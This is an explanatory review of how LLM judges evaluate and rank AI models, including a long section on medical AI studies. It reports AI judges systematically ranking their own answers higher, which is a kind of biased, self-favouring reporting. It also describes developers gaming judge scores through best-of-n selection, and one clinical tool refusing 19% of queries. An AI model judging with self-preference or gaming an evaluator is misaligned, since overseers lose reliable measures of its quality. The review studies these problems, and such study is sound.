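Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that ranks its own answer first may be right. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from four companies answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first by a wide margin, so that figure alone does not show favouritism.

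Their main measure therefore keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

$$\text{bias} = \text{average rank from the other judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}$$

If the other seven judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, that model's bias is +2. All eight judges had a positive bias, which averaged 1.22 positions and ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

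Hiding the models' names barely changed the judges' bias. On the 200 questions that Ansari and colleagues ran both ways, the bias was 1.24 with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The judges were probably responding to a style, or a kind of evidence, that they also use in their own answers.

The other judges' average can be wrong. If they dismiss a correct point in a model's answer, the model will look biased when it judges its own answer and credits that point. Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed their physician review, so they can't rule this out.

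In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) avoided the problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes a test. They compared how often a judge passed its own failed work with how often it passed failed work by unrelated models. On the coding benchmark, eight of the 12 judges passed their own failed work clearly more often. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own, but it judged 97% of the tests correctly, so the 20 is probably a ratio between two small error rates.

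No program can check the answers on HealthBench, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. Self-preference moved scores by up to 10 points, which could reorder the leading models.

A larger panel reduces the effect of a judge's bias toward its own answer but doesn't remove it. If a judge moves its own answer up by $D$ positions, the answer's average rank on a panel of $n$ improves by $D/n$. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this is $2.94/8$, or 0.37 positions, and on a panel of three it would be nearly a whole position. Claude Sonnet 5 also had a judge on the panel, but gained only 0.08. Sol finished slightly ahead of Sonnet, with an average rank of 4.30 against 4.39. Without each model's vote for itself, the averages become about 4.67 and 4.47, which puts Sonnet ahead.

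The cleanest solution is to use only judges that are not themselves being evaluated. When every strong model is being evaluated, the evaluator can instead exclude each model from judging its own answers, and preferably exclude related models too. A different set of judges then grades each model, and some sets grade more harshly than others, so it helps to report the ranking with and without these exclusions.

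An evaluator can also test for family bias before any expert has graded the answers. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared the scores a judge gave to related and unrelated models, then checked whether a control judge from another family produced the same gap. They found no family bias among the judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. But they point out that judges that agree can all be wrong, and no expert has yet graded the coach's answers.

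### Medical answers with missing information

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) tested a panel on a question that depends heavily on judgement. It took 50 health conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message in each, and had four models reply. A good reply would acknowledge that something was missing, express uncertainty, or ask a question. The same four models then judged all 200 replies. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the replies without seeing the models' names or the judges' verdicts.

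All four judges accepted more of those 50 replies than the stricter clinician did. The judges accepted between 66% and 84%, and that clinician accepted 52%. The other clinician accepted 70%, and only GPT-5.5 accepted clearly more than that.

Combining the verdicts did not reliably improve agreement with either clinician. The table gives kappa, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Whose verdict counts | Stricter clinician | More lenient clinician |
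|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.45) | 0.40 (0.11 to 0.64) |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 0.55 (0.30 to 0.77) | 0.45 (0.19 to 0.65) |
| At least three of the four judges | 0.39 (0.07 to 0.63) | 0.33 (0.04 to 0.55) |
| All four judges | 0.56 (0.27 to 0.79) | 0.38 (0.14 to 0.58) |

The intervals are so wide that the order of the rows could be due to chance. Requiring all four judges to accept a reply does well when scored against the stricter clinician, but only because it makes the panel stricter, and the advantage disappears when it is scored against the other clinician. The two clinicians agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.47. Afrasyab suggests that they may hold different but defensible policies, one of asking for the missing facts before advising and the other of giving conditional advice straight away.

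Another weakness of the sample is that its 50 replies came from only 33 different prompts. According to Afrasyab's own audit, the deletion cut off 24 of these prompts mid-word, and 14 were still answerable. Afrasyab also founded the company that paid for the study, but the finding that the judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician doesn't depend on Afrasyab's labels.

The panel did help with self-preference. As the only judge, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, the second-best result of the four models. The other three judges put its rate at 30%, which dropped it to third. About a third of that gap reflects GPT-5.5's leniency towards every model, and the rest is too uncertain in this sample to prove self-preference. The full panel also ranked GPT-5.5 third, and its ranking of the four models stayed the same when Afrasyab removed any one judge.

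### Panels that matched the experts

In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a panel of ten LLM judges checked whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. On summaries from a system built on GPT-4o, the panel agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The panel also did better than any of its members. On summaries from a second system, its lead over a single physician was only 0.02.

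Rouillard and colleagues make the most detailed case for a medical panel. They used records from a public hospital in Johannesburg that Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had collected to compare AI models with ward doctors in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 cases and agreed on a diagnosis for each. They then scored 330 diagnoses by AI models and ward doctors from 1 to 5 on accuracy, the list of alternative diagnoses, reasoning and patient safety. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were given the specialists' answer and scored the same diagnoses, and the panel's score was their average. Other specialists rescored 30 of the diagnoses from the same information.

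The panel's scores were about one point lower than the specialists' on average. Rouillard and colleagues corrected this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from the judges' scores to the specialists' without reversing the order of any two scores. After this calibration, the panel matched or beat the human re-scorers on nearly every measure.

The calibration used the first specialists' scores, which gave the panel an advantage the re-scorers didn't have. Rank correlation is a fairer comparison, since calibration barely changes it. When Rouillard and colleagues resampled the 30 diagnoses, the uncalibrated panel had a higher rank correlation than the re-scorers in 76% to nearly 100% of the resamples, depending on which score they compared. This is good evidence that the panel could replace a second pair of specialists for this task, at least in this hospital.

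Among diagnoses that the first specialists considered dangerous, the panel scored 4.2% as much safer, compared with 16.7% for the re-scorers. This safety result is weaker than it looks, because the re-scorers' figure is based on only one or two errors and the panel's scores were uncalibrated. A judge that scores a point too harshly will rarely rate a dangerous diagnosis as safe, so raising the panel's scores to match the specialists' could produce more of these errors.

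Voting added only a little to the panel's performance. On diagnostic accuracy, the panel's rank correlation with the specialists was 0.68, compared with 0.64 to 0.65 for its individual members. Its rate of severe safety errors was no lower than the 3.2% of its best member, o3. On five of the eight diagnoses where at least one judge made a severe error, most of the judges made it.

The specialists' reference answer probably mattered more. It let judges compare each response with a known diagnosis instead of rating its quality in general, which leaves less room for taste. This may also explain why Rouillard and colleagues found no self-preference. Judges scored diagnoses from their own company's models at most 0.04 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Afrasyab's judges had no reference answer, and no one used expert scores to correct their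 shared leniency.

The same distinction applies to Verga and colleagues' evidence for diverse panels, some of which comes from questions with a known answer. Kohli adds that Verga and colleagues compared the panel with the average judge, and a panel can do better than its average member and still do worse than its best one. On one of Kohli's datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%, because weaker judges outvoted Sonnet.

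A panel can still be useful when its judges share errors. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members despite being worth only 2.6 votes, perhaps because no member was far ahead of the others. Without expert labels, an evaluator can't identify the best judge, so a panel is a sensible hedge against picking a bad one.

### Choosing the members and the rule

Judge quality should take priority over variety. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families, self-preference fell but didn't disappear. Most of the reduction came from including good judges, and less of it from mixing families. Three to five judges are usually enough. Bedi and colleagues chose one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta because they wanted an odd number to reduce ties. An odd number matters little if the jury averages its scores.

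An evaluator with about 200 expert-labelled items can estimate $r$ for the candidates and try leaving out each judge in turn. In Kohli's panel, removing any one of six judges raised accuracy. More complex ways of weighting the votes helped much less, and the reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Whether a panel should require a majority or a unanimous vote to pass an answer depends partly on how much the judges' errors overlap. Suppose each of three judges has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous answer. If they err independently, a majority passes it 10.4% of the time, and all three pass it 0.8% of the time. If they always agree on 60% of answers and err independently on the rest, a majority passes it 16.2% of the time and all three pass it 12.3% of the time, so unanimity loses most of its advantage. With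 the same overlap, if each judge also rejects 20% of good answers, the unanimity rule rejects about 32% of them, compared with 16% under majority voting.

Afrasyab's small sample shows a similar pattern. The stricter clinician rejected 24 of the 50 replies. The panel passed 12 of these when three of its four votes were enough, and eight when all four were required.

Disagreement between judges can help an evaluator decide which items to send to experts. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right on 91% of the items where all nine judges agreed and on 63% of the rest. But the judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, so sending all of those to experts would save less than a third of the work. It would also miss 29 items on which all nine judges gave the same wrong answer. Experts should also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts to estimate how many are wrong.

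Conflict between the panel and an existing human decision is also a useful signal. Rouillard and colleagues had the panel score AI diagnoses against the ward doctors' diagnoses, with low safety scores meaning that the two conflicted badly. The lower the score, the more likely the specialists were to reject the ward's diagnosis. Bassett and colleagues took 20 cases where the models disagreed most with the specialists themselves and had the two most senior panels review them. The reviews favoured the models overall. The cases were few and deliberately extreme, but the result is a reason to get a second expert opinion before counting a conflict with an expert as the judge's mistake.

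## Turning verdicts into a ranking

To call one model the best, an evaluator has to reduce a judge's thousands of verdicts to one number per model. The simplest is an **average score**, such as the 77.9% that Bencheck and colleagues reported for GPT 5 in law. An average is easy to read, but it depends on how hard the questions are and how harshly the judge grades, so scores from different tests aren't directly comparable.

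A **win rate** is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, usually with a tie counting as half a win. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini came joint first in MedHELM with a win rate of 66%. A model's win rate depends on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on six of ten benchmarks, so A has a win rate of 60% and B has 40%. B's developer then enters a second model that is slightly worse than B on every benchmark. A also beats the new model on six benchmarks, so its win rate stays at 60%. B beats the new model on all ten, so B's win rate rises to 70% and B takes first place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Perlitz and colleagues on gaming a ranking in this way.

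A **Bradley–Terry rating**, named after two statisticians who published the method in 1952, allows for the strength of the opponents. It gives each model a strength $\theta$ and assumes that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a model whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's wins 73% of the time. Software finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two anonymous answers to their own prompt, ranks models this way. It counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, then rescales the strengths into four-digit scores, which doesn't affect the order.

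Bradley–Terry ratings wouldn't stop B's developer, because they rank models in the same order as total wins when every pair meets equally often. They also assume that all models can be placed on a single scale of strength. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, they predict that A beats C 69% of the time. Real preferences may not work like that, since A could be better at code and C at poetry. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, point out that the ratings then depend on which pairs the website shows most often, and that collecting more votes doesn't help. They correct for this by giving more weight to votes on pairs that the website was unlikely to show.

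### Where the uncertainty comes from

A different set of questions would have given different scores. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average difference is then uncertain by about 3 points either way, which is six times GPT 5's lead over GPT 5.1 in law.

The uncertainty can be much larger when votes are scarce. Sargent and colleagues looked at the maths leaderboard of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) in October 2026. The top model could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th, and the top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

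The judge also adds some noise. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but not the noise from the choice of questions, because ten runs on 100 questions still cover only 100 questions.

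Results also depend on how the judge is prompted. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) checked whether 18 LLMs could stand in for a human annotator on 20 datasets. When the models were asked to reason step by step, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, compared with 95 when each model used whichever prompting technique turned out best for it. The best single technique, a majority vote over three kinds of prompt, produced 83 passes, so an evaluator who is unsure how to prompt a judge can reasonably run several versions and take the majority verdict.

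### Correcting for the judge's errors

More questions and more runs won't remove a judge's systematic errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for them with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. It needs two facts about the judge. **Sensitivity** is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and **specificity** is the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge's pass rate is made up of good answers that it rightly passes and bad answers that it wrongly passes:

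$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and passes 72% of one model's answers and 69% of another's. The first model's true pass rate is $(0.72 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6 = 0.70$, and the second's is $0.39/0.6 = 0.65$.

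Now suppose the first model writes more fluently, so the judge marks more of its wrong answers as correct, and the judge's specificity on that model's answers is only 0.6. The model's true rate is then $(0.72 + 0.6 - 1)/0.5 = 0.64$, and it drops to second place.

| | Observed | Corrected with the same error rates | Corrected with each model's own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
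| Second model | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

An evaluator therefore has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model. If the judge is better than chance, correcting every model's score with the same pair of error rates can't change the order. It only widens the gaps, here from three points to five, which makes a wrong ranking look more decisive.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this in real data. Two LLM judges graded answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The judges' raw scores put it about 12 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 22 points behind under one judge and 33 under the other. The confidence intervals excluded zero each time, so the wrong ranking would have looked statistically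 significant to a reader.

The judges were close to useless on Gemma's biology answers. A common measure of a test's quality is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 when a judge's verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are correct. For Gemma it was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. An evaluator who had calculated these figures first would have seen the problem. In maths the measure looked acceptable for both models, yet both judges still put Gemma about four points behind Qwen when the two were practically tied.

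The correction also makes scores less precise. Suppose experts label 100 good and 100 bad answers to estimate the error rates of the judge in the example. Even with unlimited test questions, the first model's corrected score of 0.70 is uncertain by about 8 points either way. If the experts had instead graded 200 of the model's answers and ignored the judge, the uncertainty would have been about 6 points.

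Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally good at recognising good and bad answers has to be right about 85% of the time before the corrected score can beat the experts' labels alone. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

### Combining many judge labels with a few expert labels

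**Prediction-powered inference** uses the same two ingredients differently. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed it for any science that has a few careful measurements and many cheap predictions. For judge scores it works like this:

1. The judge grades a large number of a model's answers.
2. Experts grade a small random sample of answers by the same model, and the judge grades those too.
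3. The evaluator takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average difference between the experts and the judge on the small one.

Suppose the judge passes 72% of 5,000 answers. On another 200 answers, it passes 73% and the experts pass 69%. The judge is four points too lenient, so the estimated expert pass rate is 68%. If the judge and the experts disagree on 16% of the 200, this estimate is uncertain by about 5.6 points either way, compared with 6.4 for the experts' labels alone. Combining the judge with 200 expert labels is about as precise as using 260 expert labels alone, which is useful but does not replace the experts.

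If they disagreed on 32% instead, the uncertainty would be about 8 points, and the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge. Later versions of the method therefore add a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{estimate} = \lambda \times \text{judge}_{\text{many}} + (\text{experts}_{\text{few}} - \lambda \times \text{judge}_{\text{few}})$$

Each term is an average grade. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the judge from the estimate, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the judge is biased, and that a well-chosen $\lambda$ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the experts alone.

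Adding an LLM judge's verdicts to human votes can make an estimate only slightly more precise. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of about 55,000 human votes between chatbots. If every vote were a plain win or loss, and wins and losses were equally common, 200 human votes plus any number of GPT-5.2 verdicts would give an estimate at most as precise as one from about 230 human votes alone.

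Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy, but it does assume that the experts grade a random sample of the answers the evaluator wants to score. If the experts grade only the difficult cases, the correction will be wrong for the rest. The evaluator also has to tune the judge's prompt on answers outside the experts' sample.

The 1978 formula instead assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same from one set of answers to another, so it can reuse old expert labels even if the new set contains more bad answers. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. For comparing models, the evidence favours prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this method's estimates vary less in large samples, and in Fiedler's biology test it was the only method that put Gemma ahead. The judge in that test was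 so bad that no correction could help much, and even prediction-powered inference put Gemma's lead at about 14 points instead of 5.

Sargent and colleagues extend the method to Bradley–Terry ratings. They also prove that unless the judge is perfect, a website has to keep collecting some randomly chosen human comparisons, however many LLM verdicts it has.

Readers can check this only if the evaluator publishes the details. Fiedler recommends stating which correction the scores include, how many expert labels the correction used and whether the models shared them. The evaluator should also report the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and say which sources of uncertainty the scores' intervals cover. When these figures look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

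### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

These corrections keep the experts and use the judge to stretch their labels. Some evaluators want to know whether they can drop the experts after an initial check. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a yes-or-no test:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the LLM judge.
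2. The evaluator sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the judge agrees better with the remaining people.
3. The evaluator counts how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
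5. The evaluator repeats this for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the expert does at least as well as the judge on 88 of 100 items, and the judge does at least as well as the expert on 80. The expert's eight-point lead is within the 20-point margin, and 100 items are enough for the judge to win the comparison. A pass therefore means the judge is not much worse than another expert would be, and an evaluator in a high-stakes field may want a smaller margin.

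Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. None passed on the full MT-Bench dataset. However, only about two experts had labelled each item, so setting one aside usually left just one to compare with.

The test uses human labels as its standard, so weak annotators make it easier to pass. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately recruit poor annotators and then announce that an LLM had outperformed them, and they ask researchers to publish how well the annotators agreed with each other.

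The original test also requires the same people to label every item, which is rarely practical with busy clinicians. Omar and colleagues, who include the original test's three authors, removed this requirement. Their version draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures whether disagreement within the group rises. By default, the judge fails if disagreement might have risen by more than 10%. About 100 items were usually enough. On one dataset with known answers, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

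Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when the annotators' chance-corrected agreement is below 0.2. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. The law students who graded GPT-5.4's human rights analyses had an alpha of 0.09 on thoroughness, so passing the test on that criterion would not have distinguished a judge from one answering at random.

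Neither version checks whether the judge's errors affect the ranked models equally. A judge could agree well with experts overall and still be too generous to one model, like the judge in the reversed example, so it is worth comparing the judge with the experts on each model's answers separately, even if the judge passes.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 human votes, they needed to remove only two. GPT-4-0125-preview then lost first place to an older version, GPT-4-1106-preview.

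In both votes, the older version lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Such upsets strongly affect Bradley–Terry ratings because each vote pulls on a model's rating in proportion to how surprising the result is. If a model should beat an opponent 95% of the time, one loss pulls its rating down 19 times as hard as one win pulls it up.

Using an LLM as the judge made no consistent difference:

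| Comparisons | Judge | Removed to change the top model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 9 of 49,938 (0.02%) |
| MT-Bench | LLM | 40 of 2,400 (1.7%) |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench rankings are less fragile because of the benchmark's expert annotators and carefully written questions. The small number of models may matter as much. MT-Bench compared only six, with GPT-4 and Claude-v1 at the top, while the top two on Chatbot Arena were versions of the same model. They also found that rankings are more fragile when the scores are closer.

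This is a worst-case test, since nobody would lose exactly those two votes by accident. It shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, which readers can't see from a table that ranks one first and the other second. Confidence intervals convey most of this information, but not all of it. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where the intervals left a single model in first place, yet removing a small share of the votes ended its sole lead.

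### When developers aim at the judge

Rankings become less informative once developers use them as targets. Out of 100 answers from a model that is right 70% of the time, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 63 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. Suppose the developer has the model write several answers to each question and shows the user only one that the judge passes. If the questions are all about equally hard, the model's true accuracy rises from 70% to 63 out of 72, or 87.5%. But its score from this judge rises to 100%, because the judge passes all the remaining errors.

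The old error rates are also useless now. With them, the 1978 formula would put the model's true rate at 117%. Training a model to score well with a judge can also invalidate the judge's error rates, but less visibly, so an evaluator needs new expert labels after each round of optimisation. A hospital or law firm comparing products should also ask vendors which judges they used in development, and then use a different judge.

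Leaderboards based on human votes have a similar problem. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that models could overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited 243 models and about two million comparisons, and found that a few large developers had tested many private versions of their models on the site and made only the best scores public. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

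Picking the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if every vote is honest. If 27 versions of a model were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

The Arena's organisers rejected the charge of unfairness and said that any developer could submit more models, but that answers only part of the complaint. If the site scores the released version on new votes alone, the lucky 20 points disappear, and the developer has merely chosen the version people like best. If the old votes still count, the exaggeration fades only slowly. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

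They also estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models shared 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain is probably real for people who ask the kind of questions that Arena users ask, but a hospital has no reason to expect the same gain on discharge letters.

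Several of the audit's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared less often than its rivals. Later work by Sargent and colleagues gives that complaint some support. The Arena showed models from Google or OpenAI up to ten times as often as those of some smaller developers, and when preferences don't fit a single order, uneven exposure can change the ranking however many votes come in. Weighting the votes would fix this if the site records how likely it was to show each pair. Weighting would not fix selective publication. For that, Singh and colleagues propose that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to about three versions at a time.

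## Two medical comparisons that named opposite winners

In June 2026, two teams published studies in which physicians rated AI answers to real clinical questions without knowing which system had written each answer. The teams reached opposite conclusions. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, found that three general models did better than two products made for clinicians. Their paper, led from the NYU Langone hospital system in New York, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found that one of those products did better than three general models.

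That product was OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and writes an answer with citations. It is free to verified US clinicians and carries advertising. The NYU team also tested a second clinical product, UpToDate Expert AI, from the company that owns the medical reference work UpToDate. The general models in both studies came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. NYU tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, while Feng and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

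### How peer review changed the NYU study

The first version of the NYU study had no physician raters. In a December 2025 preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues tested older general models and the two clinical tools on 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 prompts from HealthBench. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored 97.0% (95% confidence interval 96.0 to 98.0), UpToDate 75.2% (72.3 to 78.1) and OpenEvidence 74.3% (71.4 to 77.2). The gap was much smaller on MedQA, where GPT-5 scored 96.2% and OpenEvidence scored 89.6%, about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

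*Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies in a *Peer Review File*. One reviewer pointed out that OpenAI had built the benchmark, the judge and the top-scoring model, and called this "epistemic circularity". The reviewer also objected that no physician had checked any of the grades, and that the general models might have been trained on both public benchmarks. Another reviewer thought it very likely that OpenAI had used inside knowledge of HealthBench when developing its later models.

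The authors replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three general models that the revised study was testing. This limits each company's influence, because a model's vote for itself changes the result only when the other two judges disagree. But each general model could still cast that deciding vote on its own answers, while OpenEvidence and UpToDate had no vote. The new panel again placed both clinical tools below the general models.

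Removing the only OpenAI judge doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI's model. In the preprint, GPT-5 led the next model on HealthBench by 6.5 points. In the published version, GPT-5.2 led by about nine points, according to the blog post *what did they actually measure?* (galsapir, 2026). The general models changed as well as the judges, so we can't isolate the effect of changing the judges by comparing the two leads.

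The more important addition was a set of 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU's private version of GPT during their work. The queries had never been public, so no model could have memorised them from the web. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three assigned to each answer. The comparison also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results.

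Among the three general models, Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. Among the other three systems, Google's AI Overview averaged 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. Every significant difference was between a general model and one of the other systems. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries. According to galsapir, the significance tests used only the 74 queries that all six systems answered.

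After the revision, the first reviewer still saw some circularity in the panel and wanted the physicians' ratings to be the primary evidence. The authors agreed, so HealthBench is supplementary in the published paper, and the main claim is based on ratings by 12 physicians across 100 queries.

The physicians often gave the same answer different scores, and their chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.10 to 0.20. The authors also report that 89% to 95% of paired scores were within one point of each other, but on a four-point scale, random scores would be that close 62.5% of the time. With averages above 3, most scores must have been 3s and 4s, which makes near-agreement even easier. The physicians agreed much more about which systems were best overall, and all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Each physician scored about 150 answers, or roughly 25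 per system, so much of the noise in single scores would have averaged out.

The authors attribute OpenEvidence's low score to communication rather than knowledge, because its lowest average was for clarity, at 2.84. If its overall score of 3.24 is a plain average of the four criteria, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three. galsapir makes a similar argument, noting that the systems differed most on clarity and least on correctness.

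The physicians' written comments suggest a more serious problem than style. The authors sorted 101 comments on low-scoring answers into types of error, and a comment could count towards several types. OpenEvidence's answers drew 13 complaints about disorganised writing, 15 about missing clinical content and 12 about missing safety information. The three general models together drew 10 complaints about missing safety information. The counts are rough, because the comments were optional and the authors chose the categories afterwards.

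### The comparison on OpenEvidence's questions

Feng and colleagues used questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. They sampled 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, and Claude Opus 4.6 lightly reworded them to remove identifying details. One question was what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass. Physicians rated answers to 620 of the questions.

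The 149 physician raters worked in 36 states, and each saw questions from their own specialty. They compared two answers at a time on five criteria, using a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with "about equal" in the middle. A custom display gave all answers the same formatting. For the main analysis, 100 raters saw only the text, while the other 49 also saw the citations.

The table shows each system's win difference (the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost) with 95% confidence intervals. These figures come from the physicians who saw only the text.

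| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 (18.4 to 30.8) | −2.1 (−9.5 to 5.3) | −1.5 (−9.3 to 6.3) | −21.1 (−29.1 to −13.3) |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 (21.5 to 37.4) | 3.5 (−7.0 to 14.1) | −13.7 (−23.9 to −3.5) | −19.4 (−30.8 to −8.5) |
| Source quality | 38.8 (31.7 to 45.8) | −2.7 (−12.1 to 6.4) | −14.1 (−23.7 to −4.6) | −22.1 (−32.4 to −12.1) |
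| Completeness | 30.9 (23.0 to 38.6) | 3.1 (−7.0 to 12.9) | −3.8 (−13.3 to 5.7) | −30.2 (−39.6 to −20.7) |
| Verifiability | 26.2 (19.5 to 32.8) | 0.5 (−7.3 to 8.1) | −8.6 (−16.6 to −0.6) | −18.0 (−26.4 to −9.7) |

OpenEvidence clearly led, but many of its wins were small. Physicians rated its answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in about 15%, and equal in the rest. If only "much better" counts as a win, OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy falls to 9.6 points (5.4 to 13.9).

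Answer length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor result. It wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. In the few comparisons where GPT-5.5 wrote the longer answer, its accuracy deficit disappeared, although the interval is wide (−13.7 to 19.1). OpenEvidence won on accuracy by 17.2 points (9.3 to 25.0) even when its answer was shorter.

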